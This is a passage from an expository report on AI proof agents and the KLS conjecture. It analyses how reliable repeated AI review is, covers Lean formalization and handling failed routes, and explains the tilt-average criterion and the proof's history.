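The checker is right 95% of the time, yet about five out of six candidates that pass are unsound, simply because there were so many unsound ones to begin with. If a second, independent checker has the same error rates, the chance after two passes is

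$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 99 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{0.9025}{0.9025 + 0.2475} \approx 78\%.$$

A third independent pass raises it to nearly 99%. Adding checks also makes rejecting the sound candidate more likely. Its chance of passing every check is 95% with one check, 90% with two, and 86% with three.

These figures assume that checks are independent, but two runs of the same model are not. Similar models have learned from similar texts, so they tend to accept the same false step. They may also consult the same references or follow the same persuasive but mistaken explanation in the draft. Suppose 4% of unsound candidates contain an error the model never detects, and it passes the others about 1% of the time. A single check still passes 5% of unsound candidates. But a second check by the same model removes none of the 4%, and the chance that a candidate with two passes is sound rises only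 from 16% to about 19%. More checks of the same kind can't help much, since about four unsound candidates will pass every time.

Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 7% of the time. The case shows that twelve clean reviews can be much weaker evidence than they appear, and that a different procedure can find an error that stronger models missed. But it isn't evidence of how often such errors get through, because Liu chose it to illustrate a system from his own group.

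Repeated submission creates a further problem. In a loop like that of Rethlas, the author agent revises a draft until a reviewer accepts it. If a reviewer passes an unsound draft 5% of the time, and each new draft is still unsound, the chance that at least one of ten drafts passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The revisions may also hide an error without fixing it. A final review by a system not used in the revisions reduces this risk.

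Small error rates also add up in long proofs. Of the 3,157 statements that Danus proved in the search mentioned earlier, the main theorem depended on 499. If each of those had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 39%. Danus records which statements depend on which, so when someone finds a mistake in one, the system can withdraw it and everything built on it. Liu lists occasional false acceptances by the reviewer as one of the system's limitations.

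### Writing the proof in Lean

The proof-checking language Lean avoids this build-up of errors because its checker tests every inference mechanically. Tsoukalas and colleagues used it to search for formal proofs, so a model could propose any number of bad proofs without a person having to read them. The search solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (about 9%). The agents failed on most problems in both groups, but a false proof had little chance of being counted as a success.

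Translating a proof into Lean can take much longer than finding it. Rethlas needed about 45 minutes to solve the algebra problem, which D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. A second agent, Archon, then took about 80 hours to write the proof in Lean, producing roughly 19,000 lines in 42 files. People only had to download papers that Archon could not access. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the same job would take one person about four to six months of working days. At Archon's rate, 100 proofs of this size would take 8,000 hours, or about eleven months for one agent running nonstop. Full formalization therefore suits the few candidates that have already passed quicker tests.

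Partial formalization can come earlier. Archon begins by stating the theorems and lemmas in Lean, with a placeholder for each proof. If an agent fills in only the final step, Lean can confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem before any of them has been proved. A plan that fails this test needs repair, even if its individual lemmas are good. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a search that uses partial formalization arranged as a graph. AI agents used it to improve the known bounds on two constants from analysis, Grothendieck's constant and Korenblum's constant, with Lean proofs supporting the new bounds. They also found new strategies for both problems.

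Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, so the statement itself needs a human reader. For KLS, two versions differ only in the order of a few words:

- There is a number $C$ such that, for every $n$, $\psi_n \le C$.
- For every $n$, there is a number $C$ such that $\psi_n \le C$.

The first statement is the conjecture. The second lets $C$ depend on the dimension, so it follows directly from the 1995 bound of order $\sqrt n$. A correct Lean proof of the second would not prove KLS. To guard against such mistakes, Ju and colleagues used a program called Comparator, which checks that the formal theorem matches a specification that people have reviewed and that the proof adds no hidden assumptions.

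### What to do with a failed route

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a counterexample. Suppose a route has a 20% chance of being workable, and an agent that tries a workable route succeeds 10% of the time. After five independent failures, the chance that the route is workable is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^5}{0.2 \times 0.9^5 + 0.8} \approx 13\%.$$

It may still be sensible to move on, because there are other candidates and time is limited, but it would be a mistake to treat the route as impossible.

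Liu describes a problem about matroids on which GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas then produced drafts in three runs, but its own reviewer rejected all three. Danus, whose workers used GPT-5.5, solved the problem. It divided the task among seven agents, ran for about five days, and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. The first four failures therefore did not mean that the problem was beyond the models of the time.

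An approach that has stalled may still work, and KLS itself offers an example from before AI agents. Between 2013 and 2023, several groups used stochastic localization and obtained bounds that still grew with the dimension. A screener in 2023 could reasonably have marked the method as stalled, but not as unworkable. Bizeul and colleagues use it in their proof of the full conjecture, with new estimates on higher moments.

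Work on a failing route can also produce the idea that succeeds elsewhere. For Anderson's problem, Rethlas had to decide whether one completeness property of certain rings always implies a stronger one. It drafted three plans for building a counterexample. Rethlas made no clear progress on plans A and C after several attempts, but while working on them it kept searching the literature and found Jensen's theorem. The theorem led it to a specific ring and to plan D, a more concrete variant of plan B, and plan D worked. Nobody showed that A or C was impossible, and a log that listed them only as "failed" would omit their contribution to the proof.

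*Towards Solving the Gilbert-Pollak Conjecture via Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a system designed around the idea that failure is most useful when it shows what is missing. The conjecture compares the shortest network that connects points in the plane using only direct links between them with the shortest network that may also add junctions. For the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the shortest network of direct links has length 2. Adding a junction in the centre reduces this to $\sqrt 3$, so the ratio is about 0.866. According to the conjecture, no set of points gives a smaller ratio.

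Language models propose geometric lemmas, and the system turns them into functions that can certify a lower bound on the ratio. When certification fails, the system identifies where the current lemmas are too weak, and the models propose new ones for those places. This process has certified a bound of 0.8559. The feedback is possible only because the researchers restricted the lemmas to a fixed format that a program can test. A general proof plan for KLS has no such format, and a reviewer who rejects one may not be able to identify the exact obstacle.

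Agents also need a record of what they have tried. Ju and colleagues found that on harder problems, agents sometimes lost track of earlier attempts and repeated failed ones. Rethlas therefore keeps a permanent list of failed paths. When all its current plans fail, it looks for a shared obstacle before drafting new ones. If 30 of 100 candidates fail because they all need the same false inequality, a note about that inequality can keep the agents from trying another candidate that needs it.

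During long sessions, Archon became less persistent on difficult lemmas as its failed attempts and pessimistic comments accumulated in the text it was working from. Ju and colleagues responded by adding a second agent that starts afresh, reviews the strategy and assigns the next task. Pharos, the successor to Danus, uses a shared list of routes with the current status of each. Its lead agent tries known techniques before inventing new ones, and every worker receives a briefing on its own route only. The lead agent can therefore compare all the routes without each worker having to read about failures on the others.

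## What is the main mathematical idea of the proof?

The main idea is the criterion on tilt averages that Song and Zhang proved.

### Tilting a measure

The reweighted measure behind a tilt average is the exponential tilt $\mu_z$, in which points far in the direction of $z$ gain weight and points on the opposite side lose it:

$$\frac{d\mu_z}{d\mu}(x) = \frac{e^{z\cdot x}}{M(z)}, \qquad M(z) = \int e^{z\cdot x}\,d\mu(x).$$

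Tilting changes the potential $V$ only by a linear function, so a tilt of a log-concave measure is still log-concave. In this notation, the tilt average of a function $f$ is

$$F_f(z) = \int f\,d\mu_z.$$

Near $z = 0$ this is a smooth function of $z$, so it has a Taylor expansion. Write its coefficients of degree $d$ as

$$\mathcal{T}_d f = \frac{1}{d!}\,\nabla^d F_f(0).$$

In $n$ dimensions, $\mathcal{T}_d f$ is a tensor, an array of $n^d$ numbers (a single number when $n = 1$), and $|\mathcal{T}_d f|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $\mu$ has mean zero, the first coefficient is $\mathcal{T}_1 f = \mathbb{E}[X f(X)]$, which measures how strongly $f$ correlates with each coordinate.

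### What the criterion says

Let $\mu$ be a log-concave measure with mean zero and variance at most one in every direction. Suppose that some number $R \ge 1$ satisfies

$$|\mathcal{T}_d f| \le R^d\,\|f\|_2 \qquad \text{for every } f \text{ and every } d \ge 1,$$

where $\|f\|_2$ is the root mean square of $f$ under $\mu$. Then

$$C_P(\mu) \le C R^2$$

for a universal constant $C$. This is the form in which Bizeul and colleagues state the result. They assume that $V$ is smooth, with curvature between two positive numbers, which is enough for KLS because such measures approximate all the others.

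The dimension $n$ does not appear in the bound, so the KLS conjecture follows if one value of $R$ works for all isotropic log-concave measures in all dimensions. The criterion does not supply that value, and each proof that uses the criterion needed a separate argument to find it.

### The Gaussian and the exponential distribution

Tilting a standard Gaussian shifts it by $z$, because $e^{zx}e^{-x^2/2}$ is a multiple of $e^{-(x-z)^2/2}$. The tilt average is therefore $F_f(z) = \mathbb{E}f(Y+z)$, where $Y$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

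The natural functions to try are the Hermite polynomials, which begin $He_1 = x$, $He_2 = x^2-1$ and $He_3 = x^3-3x$. For the second,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y+z)^2 - 1\big] = z^2,$$

and in general the tilt average of $He_d$ is $z^d$. The mean square of $He_d$ is $d!$, so the function $f = He_d/\sqrt{d!}$ has $\|f\|_2 = 1$ and

$$F_f(z) = \frac{z^d}{\sqrt{d!}}.$$

Its only non-zero coefficient is $\mathcal{T}_d f = 1/\sqrt{d!}$. Any other $f$ with finite mean square is a constant plus a sum of terms $a_k He_k/\sqrt{k!}$, where $\sum a_k^2 \le \|f\|_2^2$. Hence $\mathcal{T}_d f = a_d/\sqrt{d!}$, so $|\mathcal{T}_d f| \le \|f\|_2$ and $R = 1$ suffices. The Poincaré constant of the Gaussian is also 1, so the criterion would be false with any $C$ below 1.

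Gaussian coefficients shrink quickly with $d$, but the hypothesis allows them to grow like $R^d$. The exponential distribution needs that allowance. Let $T$ be exponential with mean one and let $X = T-1$. Tilting changes the decay rate of $T$ from 1 to $1-z$. For $f = e^{aT}$ with $0 < a < 1/2$, the family of functions that gives Poincaré ratios close to 4, this leads to

$$F_f(z) = \frac{1-z}{1-z-a}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_d f = \frac{a}{(1-a)^{d+1}}.$$

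As $a$ approaches $1/2$, these coefficients grow almost like $2^d$.

To find the worst function for each $d$, expand the tilting factor $(1-z)e^{zT}$ in powers of $z$. This gives

$$\mathcal{T}_d f = \mathbb{E}\left[f\cdot\left(\frac{T^d}{d!} - \frac{T^{d-1}}{(d-1)!}\right)\right].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible value with $\|f\|_2 = 1$ is the root mean square of the polynomial in brackets. This equals $\binom{2d-2}{d-1}^{1/2}$, which follows from the moments $\mathbb{E}T^k = k!$.

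| Degree $d$ | Largest coefficient, Gaussian | Largest coefficient, exponential | $2^d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2.45 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 8.37 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 220 | 1,024 |

The exponential column stays below $2^d$, and no smaller base works for large $d$, so the best $R$ is 2. The Poincaré constant is 4, which again equals $R^2$.

Bizeul and colleagues remark that the geometric bound also lets $F_f$ extend to complex vectors $z$ of length less than $1/R$. In the exponential example, the denominator vanishes at $z = 1-a$, just outside the disc of radius $1/2$. Bizeul and colleagues do not know whether the criterion can be proved using complex analysis.

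### From all functions to polynomials

The calculation for the exponential distribution works for every measure. Expanding $e^{z\cdot x}/M(z)$ in powers of $z$ gives a sequence of polynomials in $x$, and $\mathcal{T}_d f$ is the mean of $f$ times the polynomial of degree $d$. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan identify them as Appell polynomials, divided by $d!$. In one dimension three rules determine them:

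$$p_0 = 1, \qquad p_d' = p_{d-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,p_d(X) = 0 \ \text{ for } d \ge 1.$$

For a variable with mean zero and variance one, the first three are

$$x, \qquad \frac{x^2-1}{2}, \qquad \frac{x^3-3x-\mathbb{E}X^3}{6}.$$

So a bound on $\mathcal{T}_d f$ for every $f$ is equivalent to a bound on the mean square of certain polynomials of degree $d$. That mean square depends only on the moments of the measure up to order $2d$. The Poincaré inequality involves an unknown worst function, which may be very complicated. With the criterion, a mathematician or an agent can work on moments instead, one degree at a time.

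The first two degrees were already settled in July 2026. For $d = 1$, isotropy gives $|\mathcal{T}_1 f| \le \|f\|_2$. For $d = 2$, the coefficient is half the mean of $f$ times the matrix $X\otimes X - I$, and Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms gives $|\mathcal{T}_2 f| \le \sqrt2\,\|f\|_2$. The exponential distribution attains this bound, as the table shows. The remaining task was to control every degree from three upwards with bounds that grow at most geometrically. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan later proved bounds, for use in a different argument, which show that $R \approx 4.7$ works in every dimension. The exponential example shows that no universal $R$ can be below 2.

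One might worry that the hypothesis is stronger than KLS and therefore harder to prove, or even false. It isn't. Take an isotropic measure in one dimension and apply the Poincaré inequality to $p_d$, which has mean zero and derivative $p_{d-1}$. The result is $\mathbb{E}p_d^2 \le C_P\,\mathbb{E}p_{d-1}^2$, and repeating this down to $p_1 = x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,p_d^2 \le C_P^{\,d-1}.$$

The same argument works in $n$ dimensions when applied to one tensor entry at a time, so a measure with Poincaré constant $C_P$ satisfies the hypothesis with $R = \sqrt{C_P}$. Therefore, if KLS is true, a universal $R$ exists. This direction takes a few lines to prove. The criterion is the converse, which is difficult to prove.

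The converse is false for measures that are not log-concave. One counterexample is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with standard deviation 0.1, centred near $-1$ and $1$ so that the total variance is one. If $f$ is $-1$ on the left and $1$ on the right, its tilt average is close to $\tanh z$, whose Taylor coefficients are all at most 1 in size. A short estimate shows that $R = 4$ is enough for every $f$. But there is so little mass between the peaks that the Poincaré constant exceeds $10^{15}$. Any correct proof of the criterion must therefore use log-concavity somewhere, and a reader or a checking agent can look for that step.

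### The proof in one dimension

Bizeul and colleagues prove the criterion with an argument similar to Song and Zhang's. In one dimension, the method is short enough to give nearly in full.

The main tool is the Laplace operator of the measure,

$$Lu = u'' - V'u'.$$

Integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[(-Lu)\,v] = \mathbb{E}[u'v']$. The smallest positive eigenvalue of $-L$ is $\lambda = 1/C_P$. Let $f$ be its eigenfunction, so that $-Lf = \lambda f$, scaled to have mean square one. Then $f$ has mean zero, and its energy (its mean squared gradient) is $\lambda$. If the Poincaré constant were huge, $\lambda$ would be tiny, so $f$ would have variance one but a very small gradient on average. The proof uses the bound on tilt averages to rule this out.

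**The iteration.** Start with $h_1 = f$. At each step, take the derivative $h_i'$ and subtract its mean to get $g_i = h_i' - \mathbb{E}h_i'$. Then set

$$h_{i+1} = \alpha_{i+1}\,(-L)^{-1} g_i,$$

where $(-L)^{-1}$ is the inverse of $-L$ on functions of mean zero. Choose the positive number $\alpha_{i+1}$ so that the energy of $h_{i+1}$ equals $\mathbb{E}g_i^2$. If $h_i$ is linear, $g_i$ is zero and the process stops.

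Write $v_i$ for the energy of $h_i$. Subtracting a mean lowers a mean square by the square of that mean, so

$$v_{i+1} = v_i - p_i, \qquad p_i = (\mathbb{E}h_i')^2.$$

The Gaussian shows what the iteration does. Start it, for illustration, from the third Hermite polynomial instead of the lowest eigenfunction. The successive functions are

$$\frac{x^3-3x}{\sqrt6}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt3}{2}(x^2-1), \qquad \sqrt3\,x.$$

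Each step lowers the degree by one. All three functions have energy 3. The first two have mean gradient zero, so they lose no energy. The third is linear with constant gradient $\sqrt3$, so it loses all its energy in one step.

**Reading the losses from Taylor coefficients.** The Laplace operator of the tilted measure $\mu_z$ is $L_z u = Lu + zu'$, and the mean of $L_z u$ under $\mu_z$ is zero. It follows that

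$$F_{-Lu}(z) = z\,F_{u'}(z).$$

Comparing coefficients on the two sides gives $\mathcal{T}_1(-Lu) = \mathbb{E}u'$ and $\mathcal{T}_{d+1}(-Lu) = \mathcal{T}_d(u')$. Apply this with $u = h_{i+1}$, for which $-Lu = \alpha_{i+1}g_i$. Each step back in the iteration then raises the degree of the Taylor coefficient by one and brings out one factor $\alpha$. Going all the way back to the first step gives, for $i \ge 2$,

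$$\mathbb{E}h_i' = \alpha_i\,\alpha_{i-1}\cdots\alpha_2\;\mathcal{T}_{i-1}(g_1).$$

The hypothesis bounds the last factor by $R^{i-1}\sqrt\lambda$, because $\mathbb{E}g_1^2 \le \lambda$.

**Where log-concavity enters.** The factors $\alpha_i$ could still be large. Bochner's identity, which comes from integrating by parts twice, controls them:

$$\mathbb{E}(Lu)^2 = \mathbb{E}(u'')^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[V''(u')^2\big].$$

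The last term is non-negative because $V$ is convex. Hence $\mathbb{E}(Lh_i)^2 \ge \mathbb{E}(h_i'')^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the choice of $\alpha_{i+1}$ give $\mathbb{E}(h_i'')^2 \ge \mathbb{E}(Lh_{i+1})^2$. So $\mathbb{E}(Lh_i)^2$ never increases, and it starts at $\lambda^2$. Since it also equals $\alpha_i^2 v_i$ for $i \ge 2$, we get

$$\alpha_i^2 \le \frac{\lambda^2}{v_i} \le 2\lambda$$

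as long as at least half of the original energy remains. In the mixture of two Gaussians, $V''$ is negative in the valley, and this step breaks down.

Bochner's identity also shows that the energy eventually runs out. If $V'' \ge a > 0$, each step lowers $\mathbb{E}(Lh_i)^2$ by at least $a v_i$. The total available is $\lambda^2$, so the sum of all the $v_i$ is finite and $v_i$ tends to zero. Let $N$ be the first step after which less than half of the energy remains. Then

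$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N > \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

**The contradiction.** For the first loss, integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}f' = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Xf(X)]$, which is at most $\lambda$ in size, so $p_1 \le \lambda^2$. The later losses satisfy

$$p_i \le \lambda\,(2\lambda R^2)^{i-1}.$$

Suppose that $2\lambda R^2 \le 1/5$. Since $R \ge 1$, this means $\lambda \le 1/10$. The losses then add up to at most

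$$\lambda\left(\frac1{10} + \frac15 + \frac1{25} + \cdots\right) = 0.35\,\lambda,$$

which contradicts the lower bound of $\lambda/2$. Therefore $2\lambda R^2 > 1/5$, and $C_P < 10R^2$. The number $a$ has dropped out, although $N$ may be enormous when $a$ is small.

### What changes in higher dimensions

In $n$ dimensions the gradient of a function is a vector, so $h_2$ is vector-valued, $h_3$ is matrix-valued, and $h_i$ has $i-1$ indices. The energy accounting is unchanged if every square becomes a sum over all entries, but the link with Taylor coefficients becomes weaker. The identity is now

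$$F_{-Lu}(z) = \langle z, F_{\nabla u}(z)\rangle,$$

and comparing coefficients determines $\mathcal{T}_d(\nabla u)$ only after averaging over all orderings of its $d$ Taylor indices and the new gradient index. Averaging can destroy information. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

is not zero, but its average with its transpose is. If the tensors in the iteration looked like this matrix, the averaged coefficients could be tiny while the energy losses remained large.

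Ordinary repeated derivatives satisfy the symmetry $\partial_i\partial_j f = \partial_j\partial_i f$. The argument needs this symmetry, but the iteration loses it by applying $(-L)^{-1}$ between one derivative and the next. Bizeul and colleagues repair the argument in two stages.

First, they show that the tensors are nearly symmetric. The second derivative $\nabla^2 h_i$ is symmetric in its first two indices. Let $\chi_i$ be the mean squared distance between $\nabla^2 h_i$ and $\alpha_{i+1}\nabla h_{i+1}$. When $\chi_i$ is small, $\nabla h_{i+1}$ is close to a tensor with the same symmetry. Keeping track of this distance in Bochner's identity gives

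$$\|Lh_i\|_2^2 \ge \|Lh_{i+1}\|_2^2 + \chi_i + a v_i.$$

The left side starts at $\lambda^2$, so the $\chi_i$ sum to at most $\lambda^2$, however long the iteration runs. Log-concavity thus limits both the asymmetry and the factors $\alpha_i$. To go from the first two indices to the first $q$, they write any reordering as a series of swaps between neighbours, which multiplies the error by at most $C^q$.

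Second, they show that averaging cannot destroy a tensor that has enough symmetry of its own. Three indices are enough to see why. Suppose that $T_{abc}$ does not change when its last two indices trade places, and that averaging over the first two gives zero, so $T_{abc} = -T_{bac}$. Then

$$T_{abc} = -T_{bac} = -T_{bca}.$$

Moving the indices round one place therefore changes the sign. Three such moves restore the original order but change the sign three times, so $T_{abc} = -T_{abc}$ and the tensor is zero. This argument does not apply to the matrix above because it has only two indices.

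The general lemma concerns a tensor that is symmetric in its first $d$ indices and separately in the next $2d$. Averaging it over the first $2d$ indices shrinks its norm by a factor of at most $\binom{2d}{d}$, which is at most $4^d$.

That lemma determines the shape of the rest of the proof. A coefficient of degree $d$ has $d$ Taylor indices, so it needs $2d$ nearly symmetric gradient indices. Going back $d$ steps in the iteration then turns it into a coefficient of degree $2d$. With $g_i$ now denoting $\nabla h_i$ minus its mean, the estimate for $2d \le i \le N$ is

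$$|\mathcal{T}_d(g_i)|^2 \le (C\lambda)^d\,|\mathcal{T}_{2d}(g_{i-d})|^2 + \frac{C^d R^{2d}}{\lambda}\sum_{j=i-2d+1}^{i-1}\chi_j.$$

The first term on the right corresponds to the one-dimensional argument. The second is the cost of asymmetry.

In one dimension, the proof returned to the first step in a single jump. Doing that here would require making about $i$ indices symmetric at once, which would worsen the bound by a factor of $C^i$ with nothing to offset it. Doubling the degree avoids this problem. By the time the proof requires symmetry in $2d$ indices, earlier rounds have contributed a factor of order $\lambda^{d-1}$, which more than offsets the loss from symmetrizing when $\lambda$ is small enough.

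To finish, let $S_d$ be the sum of $|\mathcal{T}_d(g_i)|^2$ over $i$ from 1 to $N-d$. Adding up the estimates, and bounding the few terms with $i < 2d$ directly from the hypothesis, gives

$$S_d \le (C\lambda)^d S_{2d} + 4d\,C^d\lambda R^{2d}.$$

Apply this with $d = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on. The chain ends because $S_d$ is an empty sum once $d$ reaches $N$. If $\lambda R^2 \le 1/(100C^2)$, the result is

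$$S_1 \le 4\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{2}{100^2} + \frac{4}{100^4} + \cdots\right) < \frac1{20}.$$

The energy losses satisfy $p_1 + \dots + p_N \le \lambda^2 + 2\lambda S_1$, so their sum is less than $0.11\lambda$. But $N$ was chosen so that the sum must exceed $0.5\lambda$. Therefore $\lambda$ cannot be that small, and $C_P \le 100C^2R^2$, a bound that contains neither $N$ nor $n$.

### What was new, and who thought of it

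Several ingredients were already in the literature. Klartag used exponential tilts on the slicing problem in 2006 and again in the 2023 paper that proved the $\sqrt{\log n}$ bound on $\psi_n$. Bizeul and colleagues cite that paper for the bound on the first energy loss and in connection with the identity between $F_{-Lu}$ and $F_{\nabla u}$. Bochner's identity and the inverse Laplace operator are standard tools.

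Another antecedent is a 2021 paper by Max Fathi on higher-order Stein kernels, which he used to study how close a distribution is to a Gaussian. The related step starts with a function $u$ of mean zero and a test function $\varphi$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi u] = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle\nabla\varphi, \nabla(-L)^{-1}u\rangle\big].$$

This moves a derivative onto $\varphi$ and leaves a new field. One can then subtract the field's mean and apply the same step again. Bizeul and colleagues call one of the ideas in the proof "reminiscent" of Fathi's construction, which does not imply that Song and Zhang took the idea from it.

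They credit the criterion itself to Song and Zhang. Their judgement carries weight because Klartag, one of the three, wrote the earlier papers on tilts and would probably recognise a restatement of his own method. They cite the criterion from the 1 October version, so it predates the constant bound. At that stage, Song and Zhang's bound still contained the iterated logarithm of $n$, the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result is at most one.

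No one has confirmed whether an agent or one of the two researchers thought of the criterion. Either could have drawn on the known ingredients, since an expert in the field would know Klartag's papers and an agent could find them in a search.

The closest comparison is with Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof. They suggested organising it around recursive estimates of coefficients, and an AI model then proposed estimating the norms of Appell polynomials. The Song–Zhang criterion requires bounds on the same norms. A model could therefore propose this part of the idea by October 2026, at least after a hint from experts, so it is plausible that an agent did so for Song and Zhang too.

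## How did the bound become constant between 1 and 4 October 2026?

The first version of Song and Zhang's paper already contained the criterion, but its final bound still grew with the dimension. Its title was "An $O(4^{\log^* n})$ bound for the KLS constant", and it proved that

$$\psi_n \le C\,4^{\log^*(n+2)}.$$

Here $\log^*$ is the iterated logarithm, counted with natural logarithms. Version 2 replaced the right-hand side with a constant.

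The change was probably in the estimates used in the criterion. If version 1 had bounded the derivatives of tilt averages with one value of $R$ for all degrees and dimensions, the criterion would already have given a constant bound. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan list three ingredients of version 1: variance estimates for polynomials of higher degree, a comparison of spectral gaps that uses curvature, and stochastic localization.

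### Stochastic localization

Eldan's stochastic localization can be described as revealing a random point gradually. Draw $X$ from $\mu$ and let an observer see the signal

$$\theta_t = tX + W_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance in each direction at time $t$ is $t$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the observer knows $X$ up to noise of variance $1/t$. Let $\mu_t$ be the conditional distribution of $X$ given the signal. As Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *A note on slicing*, explain, its density relative to $\mu$ is proportional to

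$$\exp\!\Big(\langle\theta_t,x\rangle - \frac t2|x|^2\Big).$$

The first term is the random tilt, and the second is the narrowing Gaussian, which adds curvature $t$. If the starting measure is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, $\mu_t$ is a Gaussian with variance $1/(1+t)$.

The method is useful because the variance of any function $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu f = \mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}_{\mu_t} f + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t} f\big).$$

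The first part is the variance of $f(X)$ that remains at time $t$. Since $\mu_t$ has curvature at least $t$, its Poincaré constant is at most $1/t$, so this part is at most $1/t$ times the mean squared gradient of $f$. If a fixed share of the variance remains at time $t$, the whole variance is at most a constant times this bound.

The speed at which variance disappears depends on the covariance matrix $A_t$ of $\mu_t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rate is at most the largest eigenvalue of $A_t$ times the variance that remains. Suppose that eigenvalue stays below 2 until time $t$. Then at least a share $e^{-2t}$ of the variance remains, and

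$$C_P(\mu) \le \frac{e^{2t}}{t}.$$

At $t = 1/2$ this is $2e$, about 5.4, in every dimension, which would prove KLS.

But the eigenvalue can grow much sooner. One example is a measure with a million independent exponential coordinates, at time $t = 0.1$. Given the signal, each coordinate follows a Gaussian of variance 10 cut off at zero. The cutoff removes nearly all of the Gaussian for most coordinates, leaving a small variance, but it removes much less for unusually large ones. About 340 of the million have a conditional variance above 6. The Poincaré constant of the original exponential measure is only 4, so the large eigenvalue doesn't indicate a bottleneck.

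In general, the eigenvalue is guaranteed to stay bounded only until $t$ is of order $1/\log n$. The formula then gives a bound on $C_P$ of order $\log n$. Klartag's sharper inequality for curved measures lowers it to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is Letwin's result from July. The exponential example shows that one can't improve this result just by keeping the largest eigenvalue bounded for longer.

### Version 1: a factor of 4 in every round

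Curvature also reduces the number of polynomials to control. In the proof of the criterion by Bizeul and colleagues, a measure with curvature $a$ and smallest eigenvalue $\lambda = 1/C_P$ has a total budget of $\lambda^2$. While at least half of the energy remains, each step uses at least $a\lambda/2$ of it, so this phase lasts at most $2\lambda/a$ steps. The argument uses only polynomials of degree below this limit. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $a = 1/\log n$, the limit is about $28\lambda$. If $\lambda \le 1$, degrees up to 28 are enough, and if $\lambda > 1$, the Poincaré constant is already below 1.

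Version 1 applied its curvature bounds repeatedly. The simplest recursion that leads to its final bound has the form

$$B(s) \le 4\,B(\log s),$$

where $B(s)$ is the bound on the KLS constant and $s$ is a size parameter that starts at the dimension. Each round replaces $s$ by its logarithm and costs a factor of 4. Starting from one million,

$$B(1{,}000{,}000) \le 4\,B(13.8) \le 16\,B(2.63) \le 64\,B(0.97).$$

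Once $s$ is at most one, $B(s)$ is a fixed constant and the rounds stop. There are $\log^* n$ rounds, which gives $4^{\log^* n}$.

Each round weakens the bound because its inequalities are not exact. If a round guarantees only that a sixteenth of the variance remains, for example, the bound on $C_P$ becomes 16 times larger and the bound on $\psi_n$ 4 times larger. The next round multiplies the bounds again. Bizeul and colleagues accordingly give the result of version 1 as $C_P(\mu) \le C\cdot 16^{\log^* n}$.

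### How large is the bound in version 1?

The table compares version 1 with Letwin's bound, with the unknown constants set to one.

| Dimension $n$ | $\log^* n$ | $4^{\log^* n}$ | $(\log n)^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 1.2 |
| One million | 3 | 64 | 1.9 |
| One billion | 4 | 256 | 2.1 |
| $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ | 4 | 256 | 39 |
| $10^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ | 5 | 1,024 | 1,232 |

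Version 1's bound is smaller than the July bound only when $\log n$ exceeds $1024^4$, or about $1.1\times10^{12}$, which means that $n$ has nearly 500 billion digits. Version 1 therefore did not improve on the July bound for any dimension that could occur in a computation, unless its constant was much smaller.

The bound in version 1 was still a large theoretical advance. Since 2022, each new bound had lowered the exponent of $\log n$. This one eventually falls below every fixed positive power of $\log n$, and even below any fixed number of nested logarithms, such as $\log\log\log n$. It still grew only because of the number of rounds, so the remaining problem was to stop the losses from multiplying. Version 1 also made the criterion public, and another team used it to prove the full conjecture within days.

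The constant bound also improves on version 1 in ordinary dimensions. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan later proved $C_P \le 25$. The comparison between the two constants then gives $\psi_n \le \sqrt{25\pi}$, about 8.9, in every dimension.

### What version 2 changed

All three proofs of KLS, including version 2, establish bounds on cumulants of every order, according to Klartag and Lehec. The cumulants of $\mu$ are the derivatives at $z = 0$ of

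$$\log \int e^{z\cdot x}\,d\mu(x).$$

The second cumulant is the covariance matrix, and the third is the array of third moments that Letwin bounded in July. Let $\kappa_m$ be the size of the $m$-th cumulant when one of its $m$ indices is fixed in the worst direction. The three papers prove, in different forms, that

$$\kappa_m \le (Cm)^m \qquad\text{for every } m \ge 2,$$

with the same $C$ in every dimension.

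This bound allows very fast growth, and some of that growth is unavoidable. For independent exponential coordinates, $\kappa_m = (m-1)!$ in every dimension. But the criterion concerns Taylor coefficients, in which the derivatives of order $m$ carry a factor of $1/m!$. Since $m!$ is at least $(m/e)^m$,

$$\frac{(Cm)^m}{m!} \le (eC)^m,$$

which is the geometric growth that the criterion permits. One still has to pass from cumulants to the tilt averages of arbitrary functions, but the growth rate is no longer an obstacle.

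The proof by Bizeul and colleagues shows that estimates of this kind were enough to make the bound constant. They kept the criterion from version 1 and proved the cumulant bounds with their own argument.

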